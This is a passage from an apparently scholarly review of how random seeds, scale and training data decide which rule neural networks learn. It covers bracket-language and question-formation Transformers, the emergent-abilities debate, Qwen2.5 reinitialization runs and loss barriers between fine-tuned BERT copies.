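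Li and colleagues compared the networks' outputs on each test string as well as their overall scores. They used t-SNE, a method that places networks with similar outputs close together on a map. One cluster has accuracy near 0% and another has high accuracy, as expected from the two rules. A small third cluster contains networks that give almost identical answers. Since t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, the underlying counts are safer evidence. The table gives these counts for the 90 networks at each depth.

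| Layers | Scored exactly 0% | In the third cluster | Scored at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

### Networks that follow the first symbol

The 18 networks in the third cluster answer true if a test string starts with an opening bracket and false if it starts with a closing one. Nobody had designed the data to include this rule. Some short strings show how it compares with the other two:

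| String | Used in | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | training | true | true | true |
| (()( | training | false | false | true |
| ))() | training | false | false | false |
| (()))( | test | true | false | true |
| ))(( | test | true | false | false |

These networks score about 55% on the test because of the proportion of strings that start with a closing bracket. Half of all strings with m opening and m closing brackets start this way, and none of those are properly nested. They therefore make up (m + 1)/(2m) of the strings on which counting and nesting disagree, which is 55% at length 20. The 18 networks follow a third rule very consistently, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that they were guessing or were halfway between the two intended rules.

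The 18 networks follow the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar strings. On the training data, that rule would accept every true string but also half of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. All 18 networks score at least 99% on that data, so they must also contain some computation that gives the right answers on familiar strings but loses its influence on the test strings.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol behaviour comes from a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training and that the network later suppressed, but only on familiar strings. Two observations fit this explanation. First, all 18 networks were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove components that no longer help, while all 60 one-layer networks trained with it ended up with the counting rule. Second, many one-layer networks that ended up with the counting rule had earlier spent a period at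 around 55% test accuracy. When Li and colleagues examined individual answers at five saved points in training, one-layer networks with accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always followed the first symbol.

Deeper networks also passed through this range of accuracy, but their individual answers did not match the first-symbol rule. An intermediate score can therefore have different causes at different depths. The vestigial circuit is still a hypothesis, because the only evidence for it is when the behaviour appears and which settings preserve it.

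### What can be put down to the seed

The population mixes 18 recipes, so the clusters on the map don't prove that one recipe can lead to several rules. The five clusters of image classifiers in the last section matched different learning rates, and recipe differences clearly matter here too. Most of the networks that scored exactly 0% have one layer, and all of those that scored at least 90% have two or three. Architecture can matter even more. When Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, every one scored above 60%.

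However, the one-layer networks trained without weight decay do isolate the effect of the seed. These 30 networks come from two recipes with 15 runs each, one with two attention heads and one with four. Of the 30, 18 follow the first symbol and 12 follow the counting rule. If each recipe had produced only one kind of network, the number of first-symbol networks would be 0, 15 or 30. Since it is 18, at least one recipe produced both kinds, and only the seeds differed between its runs. Both recipes probably produced both kinds, because the number of heads had no significant effect on accuracy at any depth.

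Seeds also matter for deeper networks. In five of the six combinations of depth and weight decay for two-layer and three-layer networks, some of the 30 networks scored above 50% and others below. The exception is two layers with the strongest weight decay, where all 30 leaned toward the nesting rule. Li and colleagues also changed the starting weights and the data order separately. The two had similar effects, and changing just one of them could change a score by more than 90 points.

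Weight decay favoured the counting rule in one-layer and three-layer networks but the nesting rule in two-layer ones. This makes it hard to argue that either rule is simply easier for Transformers to learn.

A second population in the same study is easier to interpret. It consists of 79 six-layer networks for question formation that differ essentially only in seed. All of them are perfect in-distribution, but their out-of-distribution outputs form two clusters, one linear and one hierarchical. Certain attention patterns on familiar sentences help predict which cluster a network belongs to. This agrees with the six-layer results of Zhao and colleagues, but it isn't fully independent support, because Qin, Alvarez-Melis and Saphra co-wrote both studies and both use the same grammar task.

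### Whether rule-following is all or nothing

Li and colleagues conclude that rule-following is all-or-nothing. This fits both their one-layer bracket networks and the six-layer question-formation networks that score 0% or 100% well.

The bracket networks form recognizable clusters, but a large share of them follow neither rule consistently. Of the 180 networks with two or three layers, 28 scored at least 90% and about 22 were close to the counting rule, which leaves some 130 in between. Only three networks in the whole population rejected every test string, as the nesting rule requires. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy settled during training in 53% of the networks, meaning that it stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all the rest of the run.

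The three-layer question-formation networks are a stronger counterexample, because they usually get an intermediate score. A score near 70% could mean that they all follow some third rule that matches the hierarchical one on 70% of the test sentences. It could also mean that each network applies the hierarchical rule unreliably. A histogram of accuracy would look the same in both cases, but comparing the networks' answers to individual sentences would help to distinguish them. Two networks with the same third rule would be right and wrong on the same sentences. If two networks instead made unrelated errors, both would be right on 49% of sentences and both wrong on 9%, so their results would match on only 58%.

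Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that both rules can exist inside one network. They took a six-layer network partway through training, when its out-of-distribution accuracy was 30%, and searched for subsets of its 48 attention heads that would follow a single rule. The search switched heads on or off without changing the weights. One subset scored 100% on the out-of-distribution test, and another scored 0% on it while remaining perfect in-distribution. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so the subsets were not just a product of the search.

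Ahuja and colleagues could still find both subsets through most of the later training, even as the full network came closer to the hierarchical rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear subset. Ambiguous data therefore seem to let a network retain both rules, and an intermediate score may reflect the balance between them. This explanation doesn't cover networks with one head per layer, which averaged about 70% even though, on average, the search found neither subset in them.

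The choice of measure can also make it unclear which rule a network has learned. Studies of question formation often score only the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved. DuSell and Cotterell scored the complete question as well. Their standard Transformers favoured the hierarchical rule on the first word but gave more probability to the linear rule's output when scored on complete questions. This is possible because a network can start with the right auxiliary and then make a mistake, such as leaving out the wrong word. The results are averages over five runs, so they don't show whether individual networks were inconsistent in this way, but they do show that the first word alone can't establish that a network follows a rule for the whole sentence.

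Some intermediate scores may come from runs whose out-of-distribution accuracy never stabilized. Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 random seeds on each data mixture and found that stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% out-of-distribution accuracy, while unstable runs ended in between. The distribution was clearly bimodal only when the unstable runs were excluded.

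## How the odds of success change with scale and data

The share of question-formation networks that follow each rule depends on the training data and the number of layers. Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of shift to explain the much-debated observation that some language model abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They argue that a larger model or more suitable data gradually raises the probability that a run succeeds, and that this looks like a sudden jump to researchers who train one network per size.

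### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. As models grow, accuracy stays close to guessing and then climbs well above it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might lower these sizes. They claimed that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from smaller models.

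Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that the scoring method creates the jumps. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with c positive and α negative. The probability of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also changes smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent,

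exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

As p rises, the expected number of wrong tokens falls at a constant rate. But exact-match accuracy on long answers, such as the 40-digit answers in the earlier example, stays near zero and then climbs steeply, so the model seems to gain an ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches on multiplication and addition problems, the jumps became smooth improvements. Adding more test problems showed that even the smaller models had exact-match accuracy slightly above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, involved just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

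Wei and colleagues had already agreed that exact matching could disguise gradual progress, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since it gives full credit when the right option is the most probable and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored the probability that LaMDA gave to each option, its jumps disappeared on some tasks.

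Both sides plotted only one network at each size, so neither could separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accepts that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but lists bimodal distributions across seeds among the discontinuities that remain.

### Learning to add and count beyond the training length

Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on two tasks that test length generalization, the ability to handle longer problems than any in the training data. In the addition task, the network receives markers that identify each digit's position, and it writes the sum backwards so that it can carry digits in order. In the counting task, it receives two numbers and counts from the first to the second. Given 5 and 9, for example, it writes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

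| | Addition | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per size | 200 | 250 |
| Longest training problem | 35 | 30 |
| Length of test problems | 40 | 60 |
| Depths compared, with 8 heads per layer | 1–12 layers | 1–8 layers |
| Widths compared | 1–12 heads, in 6 layers | 1–16 heads, in 4 layers |

At the smallest sizes, no network could add the longer numbers, and the scores formed a single peak near zero. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring one. The high-scoring group appeared abruptly, without the scores first spreading out and gradually separating, as they might have if every network had been improving a little with size.

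Zhao and colleagues conclude from the Wasserstein distances that highly successful addition networks first appear at 3 layers or at 2 heads per layer, and they interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The depth threshold is slightly uncertain because an appendix lists two-layer networks among the most clearly bimodal. The minimum depth is clearer for counting, where one-layer networks were almost perfect at the training lengths but none generalized to length 60, regardless of width.

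Zhao and colleagues count an addition run as a success if its accuracy exceeds 20%. Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs and their mean score both rise gradually with size, except between two and three layers. The overall mean therefore also rises fairly smoothly, while the most common score jumps, as it did in question formation.

Success becomes possible at one network size and becomes the usual result only at a larger one. A researcher who trains one network per size will probably notice only the larger threshold. This account partly agrees with each side of the dispute. Individual networks do differ sharply, as Wei and colleagues supposed, but the size at which an ability seems to emerge may be well above the size it requires.

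The groups also persist on the continuous error score, but the evidence for how many groups there are is weaker. The failing runs have widely scattered losses, and only a quarter of the runs fail even in the setting with the clearest split, so the failures form a low, broad bump on a long tail.

These results don't refute the metric explanation for the GPT-3 arithmetic problems. The number of wrong tokens on those problems fell smoothly across four separately trained models, which would be a surprising coincidence if each model had either mastered the task or failed. Some jumps may come from the metric and others from the seed.

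### How a gradual change looks like a leap

An invented example shows how the second kind of jump arises. Suppose that failed runs always score 2% and successful runs always score 96%, and that the share of runs that succeed rises by 20 percentage points with each step in size. Curves A and B in the table show what two researchers might see if each trained one network per size.

| Size | Share of successes | Mean accuracy | Most common score | Curve A | Curve B |
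|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20.8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 39.6% | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| 4 | 60% | 58.4% | 96% | 96% | 2% |
| 5 | 80% | 77.2% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 96.0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The researcher with curve A would probably report that the ability emerges at size 4, but the share of successes rises no faster there than anywhere else. If the runs are independent, 61% of all curves have a single leap and no reversal. The leap comes at size 4 in 23% of all curves, at size 3 or 5 in 31%, and at size 2 or 6 in 8%. The other 39% fall back at least once, like curve B.

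Curves of both kinds appear in the real data. For each seed number, Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy against size and calculated two measures, linearity and breakthroughness. Linearity divides the total rise in accuracy by the root mean square of the steps between neighbouring sizes. Breakthroughness divides it by the median size of those steps, so one large leap among many small steps gives a high value. In the table, the mean has a linearity of 5. Curve A has a linearity of 2.2, and its breakthroughness is infinite because its median step is zero.

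On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear. Researchers using the same recipe would have reported either emergence or steady progress, depending on which of these seeds they ran. These are the extremes among 250 curves, so they don't show how common each pattern is. The seed number itself has no significance, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

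### How larger models can do worse on average

Counting also produced a stranger result. With the depth fixed at four layers, mean accuracy fell as the networks got wider and then recovered, forming a U. A changing group share can cause this even if the successful networks keep improving. When failed runs score close to zero, the formula for the mean of a mixture reduces to

mean ≈ q μ₁

where q is the share of successes and μ₁ is their mean score. The mean falls whenever q shrinks by a larger factor than μ₁ grows. Suppose 80% of narrow networks succeed with a mean score of 85%, 50% of medium ones succeed with 92%, and 90% of wide ones succeed with 97%. The overall means are 68%, 46% and 87%.

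This matches what Zhao and colleagues observed. Among counting networks that scored above 50%, mean accuracy rose steadily with width, and the U-shaped curve came from changes in the share of runs that scored above 50%. They do not explain why extra width made success less likely over part of the range. Extra depth did not have this effect.

They connect the result to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. When researchers later tested even larger models, performance on most of the winning tasks followed a U-shaped curve. It is unknown whether seeds contributed to those curves, since checking would require retraining the models.

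### Multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5

According to *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a widely studied family of research models, training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper method on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output head, which converts the network's final internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 different reinitializations.

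The smaller model's results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture. At 5%, most runs scored close to 0% on the MMLU test. At 10%, one group of runs scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. Adding more task data had much the same effect as increasing model size had on addition.

In the 10% mixture, the two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions (dip test, p < 0.001). But pretraining loss across 80 runs had a single, smooth, nearly symmetric peak, so general differences in how well training went are unlikely to explain the groups. A developer who monitored only the pretraining loss would miss them.

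The experiment included only a few mixtures, so it cannot show how gradually the shares change between them. They may change quickly. In the question-formation experiments, mean accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences rose from near 0% to about 80% once hierarchy-inducing sentences made up 10% of the mixture.

With 10% MMLU data, the larger Qwen model scored around 25% or higher in every run. Its runs split into two groups only in mixtures with less MMLU data. This fits the idea that larger models need fewer examples, but the larger model also saw each question more times, because it trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two. The number of runs is also unclear. The main text reports 80 for both models, while an appendix reports 20 per mixture for the larger one. If no runs failed, the failure rate is below about 4% with 95% confidence for 80 runs, but could be as high as 14% for 20.

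MMLU questions have four options, so a network that picked letters at random would score about 25%. The low-scoring group scored near 0%, which means that its networks hardly ever produced a valid answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, and say that the networks in the second group reliably answer with one of the letters. Those that score about 25% have learned the format without showing any knowledge, and only the ones clearly above 25% also recovered some of what the original model knew. The split between the groups is therefore evidence that seeds affect whether a network learns to answer in the required format, but not that they determine whether it knows history or law.

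Language models can have relevant knowledge that they cannot yet express by choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models of 7 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU in two ways. The models averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing, when they had to choose a letter, but 37.5% when the test compared the probabilities they gave to the wording of each answer.

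### Whether new top layers can stand in for new training runs

All 80 networks came from one pretrained model with two parts reinitialized, so they started with the same features and stored knowledge in their other layers. The experiment therefore measures how much outcomes vary given one set of lower layers. Pretraining each network independently would produce different lower layers, which could change the share of networks in each group. A share of 50% in this experiment might be 20% or 90% with lower layers from a different seed.

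The shared layers probably make the networks more alike than networks from independent runs would be. But the method could also exaggerate their differences. A random layer on top of a trained network disrupts abilities that the layers below still support, and the networks had only a short time to recover them. Some may have needed a few more steps. Ordinary pretraining lasts far longer and has no such repair phase.

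Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a simulation of independent runs. They justify it by the idea that abilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, which is why they chose news text as the competing material. The experiment convincingly tests whether relearning a skill can have two outcomes in a real language model, but it gives much weaker grounds for estimating how often a fully retrained model would lack the skill.

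### Evidence from full pretraining runs

Van der Wal and colleagues' ten-seed sets of Pythia models allow a more direct test at small sizes. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used them to check four simple abilities in models from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One was copying, in which the model is given a string of numbers twice and has to supply the last number of the repetition. Some of the smaller models never learned this, depending on the seed, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the abilities earlier on average. Working out which of two people receives something in a sentence was harder, and most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small often lacked this ability.

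These are complete pretraining runs on ordinary text, so they avoid the main weakness of the Qwen experiment. But Baherwani and colleagues judged each ability from a single prompt and counted it as present if the correct token was the model's most probable prediction, so every run had to be either a success or a failure. The results therefore show that the odds of passing rise with size, but not that the models form two separate peaks. The graphs of individual runs give some evidence for two peaks, because the probability of the correct token stays very low and then rises sharply between two saved checkpoints.

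Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger networks succeed more often because they have more attention heads, each with an independent chance of learning a useful attention pattern. If each head had a 5% chance, at least one would succeed in 34% of networks with 8 heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. In their experiments, they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability into the last one without it. This recovered most of the gain between the two checkpoints, so the earlier network was mainly missing the right attention patterns.

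This is only a hypothesis, although some experiments on artificial tasks support it. When Baherwani and colleagues trained networks to calculate each output bit from three of 16 input bits, extra heads consistently lowered the loss, but extra layers did not help. One-layer networks solved the task reliably, while those with 8 or 12 layers failed to do so within 10,000 steps. Whether a larger network is more likely to succeed therefore depends on which dimension grows.

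Above 410 million parameters, there seems to be no published study that tests for separate groups across full pretraining runs. The closest studies are about noise. For *Signal and Noise*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They were studying how reliably benchmarks rank models and did not report whether the runs formed groups, but they released the models, so others could check. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that training first on artificial strings raised average scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds. The similar gains are evidence that the average effect is reliable, but if 20% of runs belonged to a separate group, three runs would miss that group about half the time.

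The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues are the most informative sample at large scale. They differ only in their starting weights, and each was trained on 210 billion tokens. Their scores are very close together, although Zhao and colleagues cite the models as evidence that results can vary widely even at larger scales.

| Benchmark | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
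| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 70.08 | 0.12 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 25.86 | 0.49 |
| MMLU, comparing answer texts | 37.47 | 0.12 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 4.10 | 0.52 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.89 | 1.75 |

These figures limit how far apart any groups of runs could be. In a sample of ten, one run can be at most 3.2 standard deviations from the average of the other nine, and the averages of two groups of five can be at most 1.9 standard deviations apart. On HellaSwag, the limits are 0.4 points for a single outlying run and 0.2 points for an even split. On MMLU with letters, they are 1.5 and 0.9 points. None of the ten models resembled the failed runs in the addition or Qwen experiments, where the groups were tens of points apart.

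Groups might still exist at this size, for two reasons. Benchmark averages combine many skills, so if a skill decides only 1% of the questions, networks with and without it will differ by one point. More importantly, all ten models may have been on the same side of the threshold. At 210 billion tokens, none had learned to choose letters on MMLU. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. Nobody has published several runs of that recipe, so we don't know whether every run would jump, or whether the jumps would come at about the same point.

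A similar problem affects the 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models*. All of them failed at two-step reasoning, such as working out a person's birth year when the text says only that they were born in the same year as someone else, and gives that other person's birth year. If every run fails, changing the seed cannot reveal two groups. Tests for bimodality are most informative at model sizes where a task is just becoming possible, so larger models will need harder tasks.

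For still larger models, the available evidence comes from fine-tuning, which starts every run from the same pretrained network. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds of one recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Three runs are too few to estimate that spread precisely (the 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points) or to show whether the accuracies fall into groups. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, so the seed affected their accuracy but not the language they reasoned in.

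## Whether the groups are lasting or some runs are only slower

A histogram of final scores shows each run's performance when training stopped. If it has two peaks, some runs may have settled permanently into a different solution. Alternatively, every run may eventually make the same abrupt improvement at a random time, and some had not made it yet. A researcher who studies a network from the lower-scoring group could therefore be looking at either an alternative solution or an unfinished version of the usual one.

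### Runs waiting for the same jump

Abrupt improvements are common in small experiments. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes shallow Transformers that make no visible progress for many steps on tasks such as adding the numbers in a moving window, then suddenly improve.

In the simplest model, a run that has not jumped yet has the same small chance of jumping at every step. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is T, the share of runs that have jumped by time t is

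F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

If every run has the same constant chance per step of leaving the low group, and the average wait is T, then 63% of runs will have left by T and 95% by 3T. Out of 200 runs, about 74 would still be in the low group at T, 10 at 3T and one or two at 5T. A researcher who stopped training at T would see two clear peaks, although every run would eventually have reached the high group.

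The constant chance is an assumption that may be wrong even when learning is very abrupt. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studied networks that must discover which few bits of an input determine the answer. The analysis showed that gradient descent steadily strengthens the right solution while the loss and the error rate barely change, so the accuracy curves look like those of a blind search that suddenly succeeds. Steady progress makes waiting times more alike across runs. The table compares a single random event with ten random stages in a row, with the same average total time T.

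| Training time | Jumped, single event | Jumped, ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5T | 39% | 3% |
| T | 63% | 54% |
| 1.5T | 78% | 93% |
| 2T | 86% | over 99% |
| 3T | 95% | over 99.9% |

With ten stages, most runs jump between 0.5T and 1.5T, so two peaks would be visible only during that period.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most direct test is to train for several times longer. The group of low runs will shrink toward zero if they are only slow, or level off at the fraction of runs that are permanently stuck. The learning rate has to stay high enough for slow runs to keep improving, because many recipes lower it almost to zero by the end, which makes slow runs look the same as stuck ones.

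A failure to jump is more informative the longer the run was trained. Suppose k low runs each train for an extra time t. If the chance of a jump per step is constant and the mean wait for a jump is T, the probability that none of them jumps is exp(−kt/T), which is below 5% if T is less than about kt/3. If 40 low runs trained for twice their original length and none jumped, that would put T above about 13 times the length of the extension.

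*Feature Lottery?* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on unseen examples only much later. With weight decay, all the runs succeeded within 200,000 steps, after an average of 8,900 steps at the strongest setting and 147,167 at the weakest. Without weight decay, none of three runs succeeded within 50,000 steps, and the paper concludes that networks need weight decay to succeed on unseen examples. But by the formula above, those three runs show only that the mean wait without weight decay is probably longer than 50,000 steps, as it also was at the weakest setting.

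The jump times of the successful runs provide a check that needs no extra training. If the chance of jumping is constant throughout training, about 15% of the jumps should fall in the first tenth. If nearly all of them do, the remaining runs probably aren't just slower to make the same jump.

Runs may also move between the groups in both directions. If low runs move up at rate a and high runs move down at rate b, the share in the high group settles at a/(a + b). When a is three times b, the share stays at 75% even though no run is stuck in either group, so this movement can be seen only by tracking individual runs over time.

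| | Trapped runs | Slow runs | Runs that switch both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group after much longer training | levels off | shrinks toward zero | levels off |
| Individual runs late in training | stay in their group | move up only | move up and down |

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known evidence for lasting groups comes from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

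The copies behaved very similarly on in-distribution examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The out-of-distribution test used pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A network that relies only on shared words would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

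| Type of sentence pair | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| With a conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many local minima (points where any small step increases the loss) that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences decide where a run ends up. They also expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated.

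These scores show that the seed has a large effect, but they don't establish that there are two groups, since one broad, skewed peak could produce the same figures. They also don't show that the differences would last. Each copy trained for only three epochs, so the low-scoring copies might just have been slower to learn.

### Barriers on the line between two networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the minima directly. They took pairs of the same 100 networks and mixed their weights in different proportions:

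θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from network B to network A. At steps of one tenth, they measured the loss of the mixed network on 512 MNLI examples. A rise in loss along the way is a barrier. Its height is

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

The five networks that did best on the word-overlap test could be joined to one another by straight lines in weight space with little rise in loss, and so could the five that did worst. Loss rose more along lines between the two sets, even though it was measured only on familiar MNLI examples. The two sets therefore appeared to occupy different basins, regions where such lines can join networks without a rise in loss.

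Mixing two fine-tuned networks often lowers the loss, so the barrier height can be zero even when the loss has a hump between them. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line from one network to the other is 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. The barrier height is zero because no point is higher than the ends, but the loss still rises by 0.3 in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height between any two points on the line, which here is 0.3.

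They used the convexity gap as a distance between networks and applied spectral clustering, which divides items into groups according to their pairwise distances. This produced groups of 88 and 12 networks.

| | Group of 88 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on word-overlap test | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on word-overlap test | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

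The models in the smaller group seemed to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. Those in the larger group used sentence structure, but this led them to predict more often that a sentence implies every clause inside it, for example that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

A histogram of accuracy would barely show these groups. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the combined curve would dip between its peaks to only about a fifth below the smaller one, which would be hard to see in 100 runs. The evidence for two groups comes mainly from the distances between the networks. Plain distance in weight space also separated the groups strongly, so it is unclear whether the barriers themselves cause the difference in behaviour.

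### Members that stay and members that drift

To test whether the weaker networks only needed more time, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to recognize duplicate questions and compared them at three stages of training. Networks near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. Some networks near the boundary of the weaker cluster moved toward the larger, better cluster.

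Both explanations therefore seem to apply to the same set of runs. The weaker group would probably shrink somewhat with more training, but its central runs were moving further from the boundary. The evidence that the groups are lasting covers only the length of the fine-tuning, and standard BERT recipes lower the learning rate throughout, which would slow late movement anyway. The two clusters also behaved more alike than those on MNLI. Their mean scores on a test with rearranged words were 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100.

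Juneja and colleagues note that behaviour varies continuously with distance from the boundary between the groups, so networks in the better group that are near the boundary act slightly more like those in the weaker group. A network's group is a useful summary of its behaviour, but it leaves out this variation within the group.

Two networks with a loss barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by a curved path with no such barrier. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two MNLI groups along which the loss on familiar examples stayed almost constant. A weaker network could in principle follow such a path to the better group without getting worse at its task. It tends to stay where it is because moving along the path would barely lower the training loss.

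### When neurons are in a different order

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can pass its input x through unchanged. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The final layer subtracts the second from the first, which gives x. If the neurons swap places along with their connections, the network still outputs x. But each weight is 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, and the averaged network always outputs zero.

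A layer with h neurons has h! possible orders, so independently trained networks are unlikely to share one. A barrier between them may therefore reflect only the order of their neurons. Benzing, Schug and colleagues tested how far this explains the barriers between image classifiers in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022). They gave two networks the same images, paired neurons with similar responses, reordered one network's neurons to match the other's and measured the barrier again.

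The barrier vanished in wide, fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but some of it remained in narrower ones. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, also kept a notable barrier in most settings, and high learning rates made it larger. A remaining barrier does not prove a real difference, since the search may have missed a better order.

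The objection is much weaker for the BERT copies because they all started with their neurons in the same order. When Juneja and colleagues searched for a better match within each attention head, the best order they found was the existing one.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's copies on the word-overlap test and joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another, with no adjustment in between. These hybrids should fail if the two copies have their neurons in different orders. Within each set of ten, the hybrids worked almost as well as the originals wherever the join was. Hybrids of a good and a bad copy also worked when the join was in the early layers, but lost much of their accuracy when it was in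 the last quarter. A similarity measure that ignores neuron order separated the two sets in the same late layers, so reordering alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison leaves out the 80 copies in the middle, so it does not show whether the change from one kind to the other is sharp or gradual.

Kwok and colleagues' results extend this to networks that share a random initialization. When a tiny change early in training made two otherwise identical runs diverge, reordering neurons did not lower the barrier between them. The barrier was already much smaller when the change came 0.5% of the way through training.

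But barriers can exist without two groups. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from different seeds routinely have barriers between them, yet their accuracies form a single peak. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. They suggested that longer pretraining might remove the groups. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining does not reliably remove barriers. On two of the tasks they tested, BERT had larger barriers after the full two million pretraining steps than after 20,000 or 200,000.

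### Runs that never settle

The grammar experiments of Qin and colleagues include runs that are neither trapped nor waiting for a single jump. They saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured how much its out-of-distribution accuracy changed between saves:

TV = (1/N) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

TV stands for total variation, and N is the number of saved checkpoints, about 150 in a run of 300,000 steps. Total variation is 0.7 points for a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there, and 30 points for a run that swings by 30 points between checkpoints, so the measure distinguishes a late jump from continual oscillation.

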